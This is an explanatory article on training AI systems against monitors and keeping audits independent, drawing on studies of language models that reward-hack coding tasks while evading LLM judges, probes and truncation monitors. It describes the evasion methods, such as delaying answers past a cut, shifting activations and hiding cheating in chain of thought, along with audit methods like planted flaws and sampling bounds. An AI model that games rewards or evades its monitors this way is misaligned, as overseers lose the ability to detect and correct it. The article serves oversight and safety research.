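The team then added two types of monitor. One was a judge, a larger language model that read each answer and rated how suspicious it was. The other was a probe, a small classifier that read the trained model's internal activations. The simplest way to use either monitor was to subtract a penalty from the reward of every flagged answer, but most coding runs with this penalty still ended in cheating.

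The judge used in training, Qwen3 235B, lost 43% of its accuracy over the first three coding runs. Wong and colleagues gave the answers from those runs to three other judges that the model had never trained against. DeepSeek V4 Flash lost 34%, Kimi K2.5 lost 33% and GLM 5.1 lost 30%, so 70% to 80% of the loss carried over to judges from other developers. Monitors are independent under optimization if training against one leaves another's miss rate unchanged, and these judges were far from meeting that standard.

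The size of the effect is uncertain because there were only three runs. The 95% confidence interval for Kimi K2.5 spans losses of 14% to 51%, and the other two intervals are nearly as wide. Wong and colleagues also caution that stronger judges or better prompts might have held up better.

Part of the losses could also come from a change in the mix of answers. Suppose a judge catches 70% of cheating answers and clears 95% of honest ones. Its accuracy would fall from 82.5% when half the answers are cheating to 70% when all of them are, even without any new evasion. Running the held-out judges on answers from models trained without a monitor would separate this effect from evasion.

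All four judges scored about equally on a fixed set of answers before training, so this test did little to predict which judge would fail. When the team used each one as the in-loop monitor, the more capable judges lost less accuracy. The model solved 19.4% of the test problems honestly after training against GLM 5.1, compared with 12.7% after training against Qwen3 235B. Letting the judge reason before its verdict helped Qwen3 235B but made GLM 5.1 less accurate.

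The biography probe showed a similar gap, detecting 68% of the invented content in its own training data but only about 30% of the cheating that emerged as the model trained. An operator who compares encoders on a fixed set of hazardous scenes could be misled in the same way, because training may produce hazards unlike any in the set.

### Random errors and systematic errors

Wong and colleagues tested how much the pattern of a monitor's errors matters by building simulated monitors whose errors had no pattern to exploit. They took the correct label for each answer and flipped some at random to make monitors that were 90%, 70% or 50% accurate. The 90% and 70% versions matched or beat real monitors of equal or higher initial accuracy, both at suppressing cheating and at preserving the model's ability to solve problems.

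The reason becomes clear from the rewards in the coding task. A successful cheat earns 3.5 points. If a monitor catches 90% of cheats and each catch costs 3 points, cheating earns on average

3.5 − 0.9 · 3 = 0.8

When cheating usually began, honest attempts succeeded about 35% of the time. An honest attempt earns an average of 0.35 · 3 + 0.5 = 1.55 points, minus 0.3 because the monitor mistakenly flags 10% of honest answers. The resulting 1.25 points are more than cheating earns, and the model can't change this by cheating in a different style, because the monitor's errors are random.

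A real monitor with the same initial accuracy offers no such assurance. If the model finds a style of cheating that the monitor catches only 40% of the time, cheating in that style earns 3.5 − 0.4 · 3 = 2.3 points. Training then shifts the model towards that style, so the monitor's average accuracy over all styles becomes almost irrelevant.

The calculation also shows why high accuracy still matters. At the same 35% success rate, a monitor with purely random errors must be more than 82.5% accurate before honesty becomes a better strategy than cheating. The 70% monitor fell below that threshold, and it did at least as well as the real monitors mainly because they did so poorly.

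An embedding monitor's errors are seldom random, because it gives a particular image the same score every time and gives similar images similar scores. A generator that finds one scene the monitor misses has therefore probably found many. Wong and colleagues recommend choosing judges for robustness and uncorrelated errors rather than for accuracy alone.

Giving a model a better alternative to cheating also reduces the pressure on the monitor. When the team replaced hard coding problems with easier ones, the share of unmonitored runs that ended in cheating fell from 100% to 60%. For a scene generator, the equivalent would be to start with rooms that are easy to furnish safely.

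### Discarding flagged answers

A developer can drop flagged answers from training instead of penalizing them. A penalty teaches the model that flagged answers are worse than unflagged ones, which rewards any change that avoids the flag. If the developer drops them, training compares only the remaining answers with each other, so the model gets less information about the monitor. But cheats the monitor misses stay in the training data and still earn the full reward.

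Results with probes fit this account. When training penalized flagged answers, the model first used types of cheating that the probe already missed. Later, its activations shifted so that the probe also missed cheating it would once have caught. Dropping flagged answers prevented this shift completely, though the model still learned to cheat in ways the probe had missed from the start. With judges, dropping flagged answers did not help.

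The result for judges is probably a better guide to embedding monitors than the result for probes. A probe reads the activations of the model being trained, so training can change those activations even when the answer stays the same. A world generator can change a separate encoder's activations only by changing the scene. So the main advantage of dropping samples in the probe experiments doesn't apply here, but its remaining weakness still does.

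Wong and colleagues also varied the strength of the monitor's signal, which they measured over the first 20 training steps as

average of |monitor penalty| / ( |reward for format| + |reward for correctness| )

The ratio of the average penalty to the average of the other rewards is about 0.2 if the penalty averages 0.3 points and the other rewards average 1.5. Runs with a higher ratio tended to have less cheating (a correlation of −0.65), and the weakest penalties didn't reduce cheating. But a higher ratio also went with larger shifts in the activations the probes read. With the heaviest penalty, which was proportional to the probe's score, 40% of runs degenerated until the model gave only wrong answers, because lowering the probe's score now increased total reward more than solving problems did.

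Evasion can develop even when cheating doesn't. In another experiment, the team trained a probe on cheating answers from three earlier runs. This probe suppressed cheating in repeats of those runs and in runs with new seeds. But in the new runs, the activations still shifted away from what the probe could detect, about as much as they had with the original probe. A developer who checked only whether the model had stopped cheating would not know that the probe had lost much of its value for later audits.

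### Low alarm scores with and without cheating

Zhou and Tao (2026), in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, asked whether a developer can tell from the in-loop score alone that training has worked. They trained another open language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on 400 short programming problems. The model earned a reward when its program passed one visible test, so it could cheat by writing a program that just returned that test's expected answer. After training, Zhou and Tao ran the programs on further tests that had not counted toward the reward.

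Two of their monitors, Cut and SCL, rely on the idea that a cheating model has its answer ready from the start. They cut off the model's written reasoning partway, have a frozen copy of the model answer immediately from the fragment, and check whether that answer matches the final one. Cut uses a single cutting point, a quarter of the way through, and its score is the fraction of attempts that match, so three matches in four attempts give 0.75. SCL averages such scores over five cutting points. A high score is more suspicious because it means the model committed to its answer early.

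Each row is one training run, with 128 answers sampled at the end. The last two columns are percentages of those answers. Most of the remaining answers failed the visible test.

| Monitor in training | Seed | Median score | Passed the visible test only | Passed all tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1.0 | 98.4 | 0.0 |
| SCL | 0 | 0.0 | 15.6 | 42.2 |
| SCL | 1 | 0.0 | 93.8 | 0.8 |
| SCL | 2 | 0.0 | 88.3 | 3.1 |
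| Cut | 0 | 0.0 | 93.0 | 0.8 |
| Cut | 1 | 0.0 | 13.3 | 30.5 |
| Cut | 2 | 0.0 | 9.4 | 34.4 |

All six monitored runs ended with a median score of zero, but the share of cheating answers ranged from 9% to 94%. That range pools two monitors, but it is nearly as wide for each one alone. The average score didn't reflect the amount of cheating either; among the Cut runs, it was lowest in the one with by far the most.

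In the runs with heavy cheating, the model had learned to begin its reasoning with generic planning, which delayed the answer until after the cut. The penalty made this easy because it applied only to answers that scored above the average of their group of eight. When all eight delayed equally, none was penalized.

Zhou and Tao used three seeds per monitor, which is enough to show that a zero score can occur with either outcome, but not to estimate how often each occurs or to rank the monitors. Even if one monitor had succeeded in all three runs and another in none, the difference would not have been statistically significant (p = 0.1). The runs with less cheating might also have got worse if training had continued past 120 steps.

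A third monitor, a probe, had distinguished cheating from honest answers slightly better than SCL or Cut did in a test before training. It failed during training because the program read the activations at a different position in the text from the one used in that test. The probe's score was about one billionth from the first recorded step, and all three runs ended with more than 95% cheating.

An operator could make a similar mistake by testing an embedding monitor on finished renders and then running it on rough previews. Adding a few known hazardous scenes to the generator's output would reveal the problem, because a working monitor should flag at least some of them.

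The extra program tests revealed the cheating because they examined what the programs did, regardless of how the model presented its reasoning. Wong and colleagues' held-out judges, by contrast, were the same type of monitor as the training judge and read the same text from the same prompt. This suggests that a held-out check is more likely to stay accurate if it uses a different kind of evidence, such as the object positions a simulator records.

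The tests were not perfect, though. With only two extra tests per problem, a program could pass them all without being a general solution.

### Penalizing visible reasoning

Developers of language models have a particular reason to keep some monitors out of training. Many models write out their reasoning (a chain of thought) before they answer, and a monitor can search that text for plans to cheat. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when the monitor's verdict becomes part of the reward. According to Zhou and Tao's summary, penalizing a model based on the monitor's verdict can suppress the visible evidence of cheating faster than the cheating itself.

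Suppose 50% of a model's answers cheat and the reasoning reveals 90% of those cheats, so a monitor that reads the reasoning flags 45% of answers. If training halves the cheating but the reasoning now reveals only 10% of it, the monitor flags 2.5%. The developer would see an 18-fold drop in flagged answers, although cheating had only halved and undetected cheats had risen from 5% of answers to 22.5%.

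Hiding the reasoning from graders may not fully protect it. Zhou and Tao cite a later experiment in which training on outputs alone made the reasoning less revealing, even on tasks not included in the training. They also cite evidence that evasion learned against some activation probes can work against unseen ones.

### What OpenAI keeps out of training

OpenAI includes this separation in its published guidelines. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (OpenAI, September 2026) proposes structured safety documentation for reinforcement-learning runs on the company's most advanced models. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines include a rule that automated graders (programs whose scores help determine the reward) should not have access to a model's step-by-step reasoning.

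OpenAI has not always followed this rule. *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, by Redwood Research, an AI safety organization outside OpenAI, discusses cases in which graders had access to the chain of thought during some of the training of recent OpenAI models. Redwood mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis of the evidence on whether this had damaged the monitors. Because developers can put a monitor's evidence into an optimization loop by accident, a written policy needs to be backed by technical limits on access.

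The guidelines also recommend live monitoring that can automatically pause a training run. The monitoring becomes an optimization loop if developers change the training in response to a pause.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company evaluates monitorability both during training and before deployment. Monitorability is how reliably monitors can detect unsafe behavior from a model's reasoning and actions.

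Even a strict separation might not keep the chain of thought informative. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studied two indirect signs that a model may be hard to monitor. The first is how well it solves problems without writing out its reasoning, because a model that does this well could leave a plan to cheat unwritten. The second is how well it controls what its chain of thought contains. Better base models and some architecture changes increased the first ability, while reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase the second. The researchers call both measures imperfect but expect more capable models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

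*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, December 2026) presents a way to counter this without using a monitor as the reward. It adds a training stage that rewards a chain of thought for its mutual information with the model's output, which measures how much reading the reasoning reduces a reader's uncertainty about that output. For a model equally likely to give a safe or an unsafe answer, the mutual information about that choice is 1 bit if the reasoning always reveals which answer is coming, and zero if the reasoning is the same in both cases.

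Bakker and Anwar tested the method on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, including one trained to evade a monitor, and report that monitorability improved in all three. The reward doesn't depend on any monitor's output, so the training doesn't directly teach the model to avoid being flagged. But it still changes the text that a monitor reads, so an auditor would have to retest the monitor on the retrained model.

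## Dividing monitors between training and audit

Once developers act on a monitor's output to improve a generator, the monitor can no longer audit that generator reliably. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* therefore recommends choosing which measures to train on and which to keep for evaluation. For the household-scene generator, the operator can divide the monitors among training, choosing checkpoints, and the final audit, keeping those for the audit sealed until then.

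Some researchers who build intrusion detectors, which look for attacks in records of computer activity, already divide their data this way. *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection* (2026) uses a set of known attacks only to choose the checkpoint. The training loss can't guide that choice because it can keep falling after detection has peaked. The paper doesn't use the final period of activity to train the model, choose the checkpoint or set the alarm threshold.

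### Which monitor suits which role

| Role | Monitor | What developers learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Robust encoder, such as FARE | An alarm score for every scene |
| Checkpoint choice | Ordinary encoder with wide coverage, such as DINOv2 | Which of 16 checkpoints to keep |
| Audit | Object positions from the simulator, and human inspection | One verdict on the finished generator |

This assignment is an inference from experiments on other systems. The training monitor benefits most from a robust encoder because the generator gets feedback on every scene, and so has the most chances to exploit a sensitivity to faint noise. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues more generally that training against a detector is more useful when the detector is more robust.

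*Held out monitors sometimes degrade even when not trained*, a post from Aether Research, offers some support. The team trained a language model on the kind of programming problems Zhou and Tao used, and penalized it with either a language-model judge or a probe. The model seldom evaded the stronger judges, and training against them seemed to make most of the other monitors better at telling cheating from honest code. When the model learned to evade a weaker judge, the evasion also worked well against another version of that judge. The team used only one model and one environment, and a strong judge is only roughly analogous to a robust encoder.

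Many false alarms are also acceptable in a training monitor. Wong and colleagues recommend setting its threshold low enough to catch most cheating, even if it then flags many honest answers. In their biography task, a judge with the standard settings didn't reduce the invented facts. A more capable judge with a lower threshold, combined with easier problems, fully suppressed them, and both the judge and the threshold were critical. However, more false alarms increase a scene generator's incentive to leave its rooms nearly empty.

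For choosing checkpoints, coverage matters more than robustness. A choice among 16 checkpoints leaks at most 4 bits, which is very little for finding a noise pattern. The greater danger is that training has moved the generator towards scenes that the robust encoder barely distinguishes, such as satellite images in the case of FARE⁴. A cluster map built on DINOv2 could reveal such a shift. The map is more reliable if the training monitor is robust, because noise learned against ordinary CLIP could mislead DINOv2 too.

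A separate checkpoint monitor also protects the audit. The monitors in the Aether experiments tended to lose accuracy gradually, so checking several times during training is more likely to catch a problem than checking once at the end. But according to the post, repeated checks can turn into optimization against the held-out monitor. With a separate monitor for checkpoints, the operator can check often and save the audit monitor for the audit.

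Evidence that involves no embedding helps the audit most. If the generator places objects in a simulator, a program can measure the distance from each curtain to the nearest burner, and a poster on the wall doesn't affect the measurement. The program covers only hazards that someone has written a rule for, so people should also inspect a sample. If the generator produces pixels directly and records no object positions, people have to do most of the checking. The extra program tests that revealed cheating in Zhou and Tao's experiment also involved no embedding.

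*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* adds that a few independent detectors of decent quality could be as good as one very good detector. If a distance check misses 20% of hazards, an inspector misses 10%, and their errors are independent, 2% of hazards get past both. Two encoders are less likely to get close to 2%, because they tend to miss the same hazards.

Reserving the distance check for the audit means training without the most accurate signal available. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* advises developers to consider guaranteeing a property by construction, where they can, instead of testing for it afterwards. An operator could follow this advice by making the generator reject any layout with paper within 30 cm of a burner. Every layout would then pass the distance check, so the check would be useless in an audit, and the generator might still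 place the paper at 31 cm. The operator would have to reserve human inspection, or rules about other hazards, for the audit instead.

A held-out check can also confirm that training worked. In a post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, Chen, Wen and Kirchner describe having AI systems develop training methods that improved a language model on several safety benchmarks at once. The best methods also did well on a held-out benchmark, in conversations designed to test the model's behavior, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

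### The price of a robust detector

Suppose a batch has 10,000 scenes, of which 100 are flawed. The operator already runs an ordinary detector and is deciding whether to add a robust one and reject every scene that either detector flags. The following calculation is only illustrative, because it uses the rates that Croce and colleagues measured for LAION's filter on photographs, and household hazards are probably harder to detect.

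| Detector | False alarms on 9,900 sound scenes | Flaws caught, no evasion | Flaws caught, all evasive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 178 | 99.6 | 28.2 |
| Robust | 772 | 98.4 | 82.8 |
| Both | 1,030 | 99.8 | 91.0 |

Adding the robust detector causes about 851 more false alarms however much evasion there is. What the operator gets in return depends on q, the share of flawed scenes with an adversarial perturbation:

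extra flaws caught = 0.2 · (1 − q) + 62.8 · q

| Share of flawed scenes that are evasive | Extra flaws caught | Extra false alarms per extra flaw caught |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.2 | 4,257 |
| 1% | 0.8 | 1,031 |
| 10% | 6.5 | 132 |
| 50% | 31.5 | 27 |
| 100% | 62.8 | 14 |

If a person needs two minutes to clear a false alarm, the robust detector adds 28 hours of work. That is about 27 minutes of work per extra flaw caught when all flawed scenes are evasive, 4.4 hours when a tenth are, and 142 hours when none are.

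The operator can compare these figures with the harm from a missed flaw. If a miss is 100 times as harmful as a false alarm, the robust detector is worth adding once about 13% of flawed scenes are evasive. If a miss is 1,000 times as harmful, about 1% is enough. When every flawed scene is evasive and a miss is between 11 and 31 times as harmful as a false alarm, total harm is lowest if the operator replaces the ordinary detector with the robust one instead of running both.

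How much a false alarm matters also depends on the monitor's role. During training, a false alarm may waste little more than the compute for another scene, and evasion is likely, so both considerations favor the robust detector. When the monitor is used to choose checkpoints, the ordinary detector has the advantage on both counts, because the operator may want people to review each alarm and a generator is less likely to evade a monitor it never trained against.

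These catch rates apply only to perturbations of up to 8/255, not to changes of content such as rearranged furniture. If all flawed scenes are evasive, but half of them evade through content changes that the robust detector also misses, the number of extra catches falls by half. There are then 27 false alarms for each extra catch instead of 14.

### What an audit sample can establish

If all the flawed scenes were evasive, the ordinary detector would leave 72 of them among the 9,794 scenes that pass, or 0.73%. The two detectors together would leave 9 among 8,879, or 0.10%. The operator can't work out from the alarm counts how many flaws remain, but can put a limit on the number by checking a random sample of the scenes that passed.

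If a share p of scenes is flawed, the probability that n random scenes contain no flaw is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

p = 3 / n

A sample of 300 scenes with no failures therefore gives a 95% upper bound of about 1% on the failure rate. Medical researchers call this the rule of three. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces its discussion in medical journals back to 1975 and describes how drug regulators use it to estimate the maximum risk of a side effect that never occurred in a trial.

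The bound offers only limited reassurance. With 0.73% of scenes flawed, a sample of 300 still has an 11% chance of containing no flaw, so the auditor could overlook that the ordinary detector had missed 72 of the 100 flaws. If the sample contains one flaw, the upper bound on the flaw rate rises to about 1.6%, and if it contains two, to 2.1%.

The rule also applies to subgroups. If only 60 of the 300 scenes are kitchens, a flawless result puts an upper bound of 5% on the rate in kitchens. An auditor who cares most about stoves might sample kitchens more heavily, but the simple bound would then no longer apply to the generator's output as a whole.

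Similar scenes provide less information than independent ones. *Salmonella spp. transmission in a vertically integrated poultry operation*, a survey of poultry farms, calculated that it needed about 300 birds to show that fewer than 1 in 100 carried the bacteria. Birds in the same shed tend to have the same infections, so the survey sampled the equivalent of 1,000 birds per shed instead. Scenes made from the same prompt could also be alike, so an auditor should draw scenes from many prompts.

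All these bounds assume that the check detects every flaw in the sample. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* tells readers of a trial with no recorded side effects to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. If a check detects only a share s of the flaws, called its sensitivity, the upper bound becomes approximately

p = 3 / (n · s)

At 60% sensitivity, 300 scenes without a detected flaw give a bound of 1.7% instead of 1%, and the auditor would need 500 scenes to get back to 1%.

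False alarms cause a different problem. *Substantiating freedom from parasitic infection by combining transmission model predictions* uses the standard formula for the probability that a random item tests positive:

p · s + (1 − p) · f

where f is the false-alarm rate. Suppose an auditor used LAION's detector, with its 28.2% sensitivity under attack and 1.8% false-alarm rate. A sample of 300 scenes would trigger 5.4 alarms on average if no scenes were flawed and 6.2 if 1% were. The auditor couldn't tell these two cases apart.

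Public health officials avoid this problem by investigating every positive result. *Sub-national modelling of surveillance sensitivity to inform declaration of disease elimination*, a study of polio in Nigeria, treats false positives as impossible because officials follow up each case until they confirm it. A person could likewise check the five or six flagged scenes within minutes. But follow-up doesn't find flaws the detector missed. If 1% of scenes were flawed, the detector would still flag none of the flawed ones in 43% of samples.

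### Measuring sensitivity with planted flaws

An auditor can estimate a check's sensitivity by secretly adding scenes with known flaws to the sample. If the check finds 36 of 60 planted flaws, its estimated sensitivity is 60%. If it finds all 60, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 5% on the share of such flaws it misses. If the check then finds no flaws in 300 other scenes, the upper limit on the flaw rate is about 1.05%. Each limit has 95% confidence, so both hold with at least 90% confidence.

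*Calibrating alignment evals* makes the same case for tests of language models, and notes that a 97% pass rate means something very different at 60% sensitivity than at 99%. If there are no false alarms, the true failure rate is 5% at 60% sensitivity and just over 3% at 99%. To measure sensitivity, the essay points to research on "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately train to have a flaw.

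Planted flaws can also keep a useless monitor out of the audit. Before training, Zhou and Tao tested four monitors on 256 answers, half of them cheating and half honest. One monitor, a language-model judge, rated a random cheating answer as more suspicious than a random honest one 50.5% of the time, which is about chance, so they did not use it in training.

The planted flaws have to resemble those that training would produce. A curtain draped over a burner by hand may be much more obvious than a hazard that survived thousands of training steps against a monitor. To get realistic flaws, the auditor can train a throwaway generator against the in-loop monitor, have people search its scenes for hazards the monitor missed, and plant those. If the check found 95% of the hand-placed flaws but only 30% of the realistic ones, the bound from 300 clean scenes would rise from 1.05% to 3.3%.

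Inspectors must not be able to recognize a planted scene by its style. One way to prevent this is to take ordinary output from the generator and change a single object. The unchanged scene can then serve as a test for false alarms. Inspectors should also control the camera, because they cannot find papers behind a kitchen cupboard door if the door hides the papers in every view.

Operators should repeat the measurement after training, because a fixed alarm threshold can fail even when the monitor still separates flawed scenes from sound ones. *Held out monitors sometimes degrade even when not trained* measures this separation as

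d′ = (average score of flawed items − average score of sound items) / standard deviation

Suppose flawed scenes score 0.9 on average and sound ones 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each group. Then d′ is 4, and a threshold of 0.8 catches 84% of flawed scenes. If training lowers both averages by 0.3, d′ is still 4, but the same threshold catches only 2%. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 restores the original detection and false-alarm rates. The operator can find this new threshold by scoring scenes with planted flaws.

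The Aether team's results tentatively suggest that held-out monitors undergo this kind of shift more often than they lose separation. But losses of separation also occurred. In one run, the model learned to declare repeatedly that its code was excellent. A strong judge not used in training also rated honest code as more suspicious, and its d′ fell from 3.75 to 1.25, a loss that changing the threshold cannot reverse.

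A monitor's threshold also transfers poorly from one benchmark to another. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) predicted this, and the prediction held for both language models it tested as monitors.

### Acting on an audit without losing the auditor

If the audit finds curtains touching burners and the developers fix the houses, the audit monitor is no longer held out. But if the operator withholds the finding, robots will train in hazardous houses.

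The operator can reduce the damage by disclosing less. For example, naming one of HomeSafeBench's five kinds of hazard reveals at most 2.3 bits. But "fire hazard" may be too vague for developers to find the fault, so they may need several attempts, each followed by another verdict. Disclosing everything once and retiring the monitor could do less damage overall.

**Replacement** restores the most independence, provided the new monitor makes different errors. A fresh set of prompts is easy to produce, and inspecting 300 new scenes at two minutes each takes ten hours. A new kind of check is much harder to find, since another encoder may miss the same flaws as the old one. The operator can test for this by running both on the planted flaws and counting those that both miss. A retired audit monitor is still useful for choosing checkpoints or for training, but it should never again audit the same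 line of generators.

**Limiting queries** keeps a monitor useful for longer. The developers might get one pass-or-fail verdict per finished generator, or scores through a method such as the Ladder. This takes almost no extra resources, but it only slows the leak of information about the monitor. The operator must also enforce the limit, which is difficult when the operator and the developers work for the same company and face the same deadline.

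**Outside custody** gives the monitor to someone who doesn't build the generator. TrojAI, a US research program on finding hidden backdoors in AI models, shows how this can work. According to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), each round of its challenge had three sets of models:

1. Research teams received a training set of clean and deliberately poisoned models, and used it to tune their detectors.
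2. They submitted the detectors to a server, which tested them on other models.
3. For a study of combined detectors, the evaluators ran the best submissions on a further holdout set of different models.

To qualify for the holdout set, a submission needed a cross-entropy below 0.44 on the server's test. Cross-entropy is higher when a detector gives the correct answer a lower probability. A detector that always answers 50% scores 0.69, and one that always gives the correct answer a probability of 64% scores 0.44.

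The server's test set served as a checkpoint monitor, because teams could revise a detector and submit it again. The holdout set was closer to a sealed audit. For the household generator, the custodian could keep the prompts, planted flaws and inspection rules private, request scenes from the finished generator, and return only a verdict. The developers wouldn't have to share the generator's weights, but they would have to trust the custodian to judge borderline scenes fairly.

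An operator without a custodian can at least prove that the audit plan didn't change. Before training begins, the operator can publish a hash of the prompts, thresholds and pass mark, then reveal the files after the verdict. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and in practice any change to the file produces a different code. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* registered the plan for its language-model monitor by hash before running it. The hash would expose any later change to the pass mark, but it wouldn't stop developers from reading the files or running the monitor early.

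A custodian also has to keep complete records. In three of TrojAI's rounds, holdout results were missing for some submissions, so the study could use only the rest. Missing results would do more harm in an audit of a generator if they were failures, because a pass on the fourth attempt could then be mistaken for a pass on the first, which is stronger evidence.
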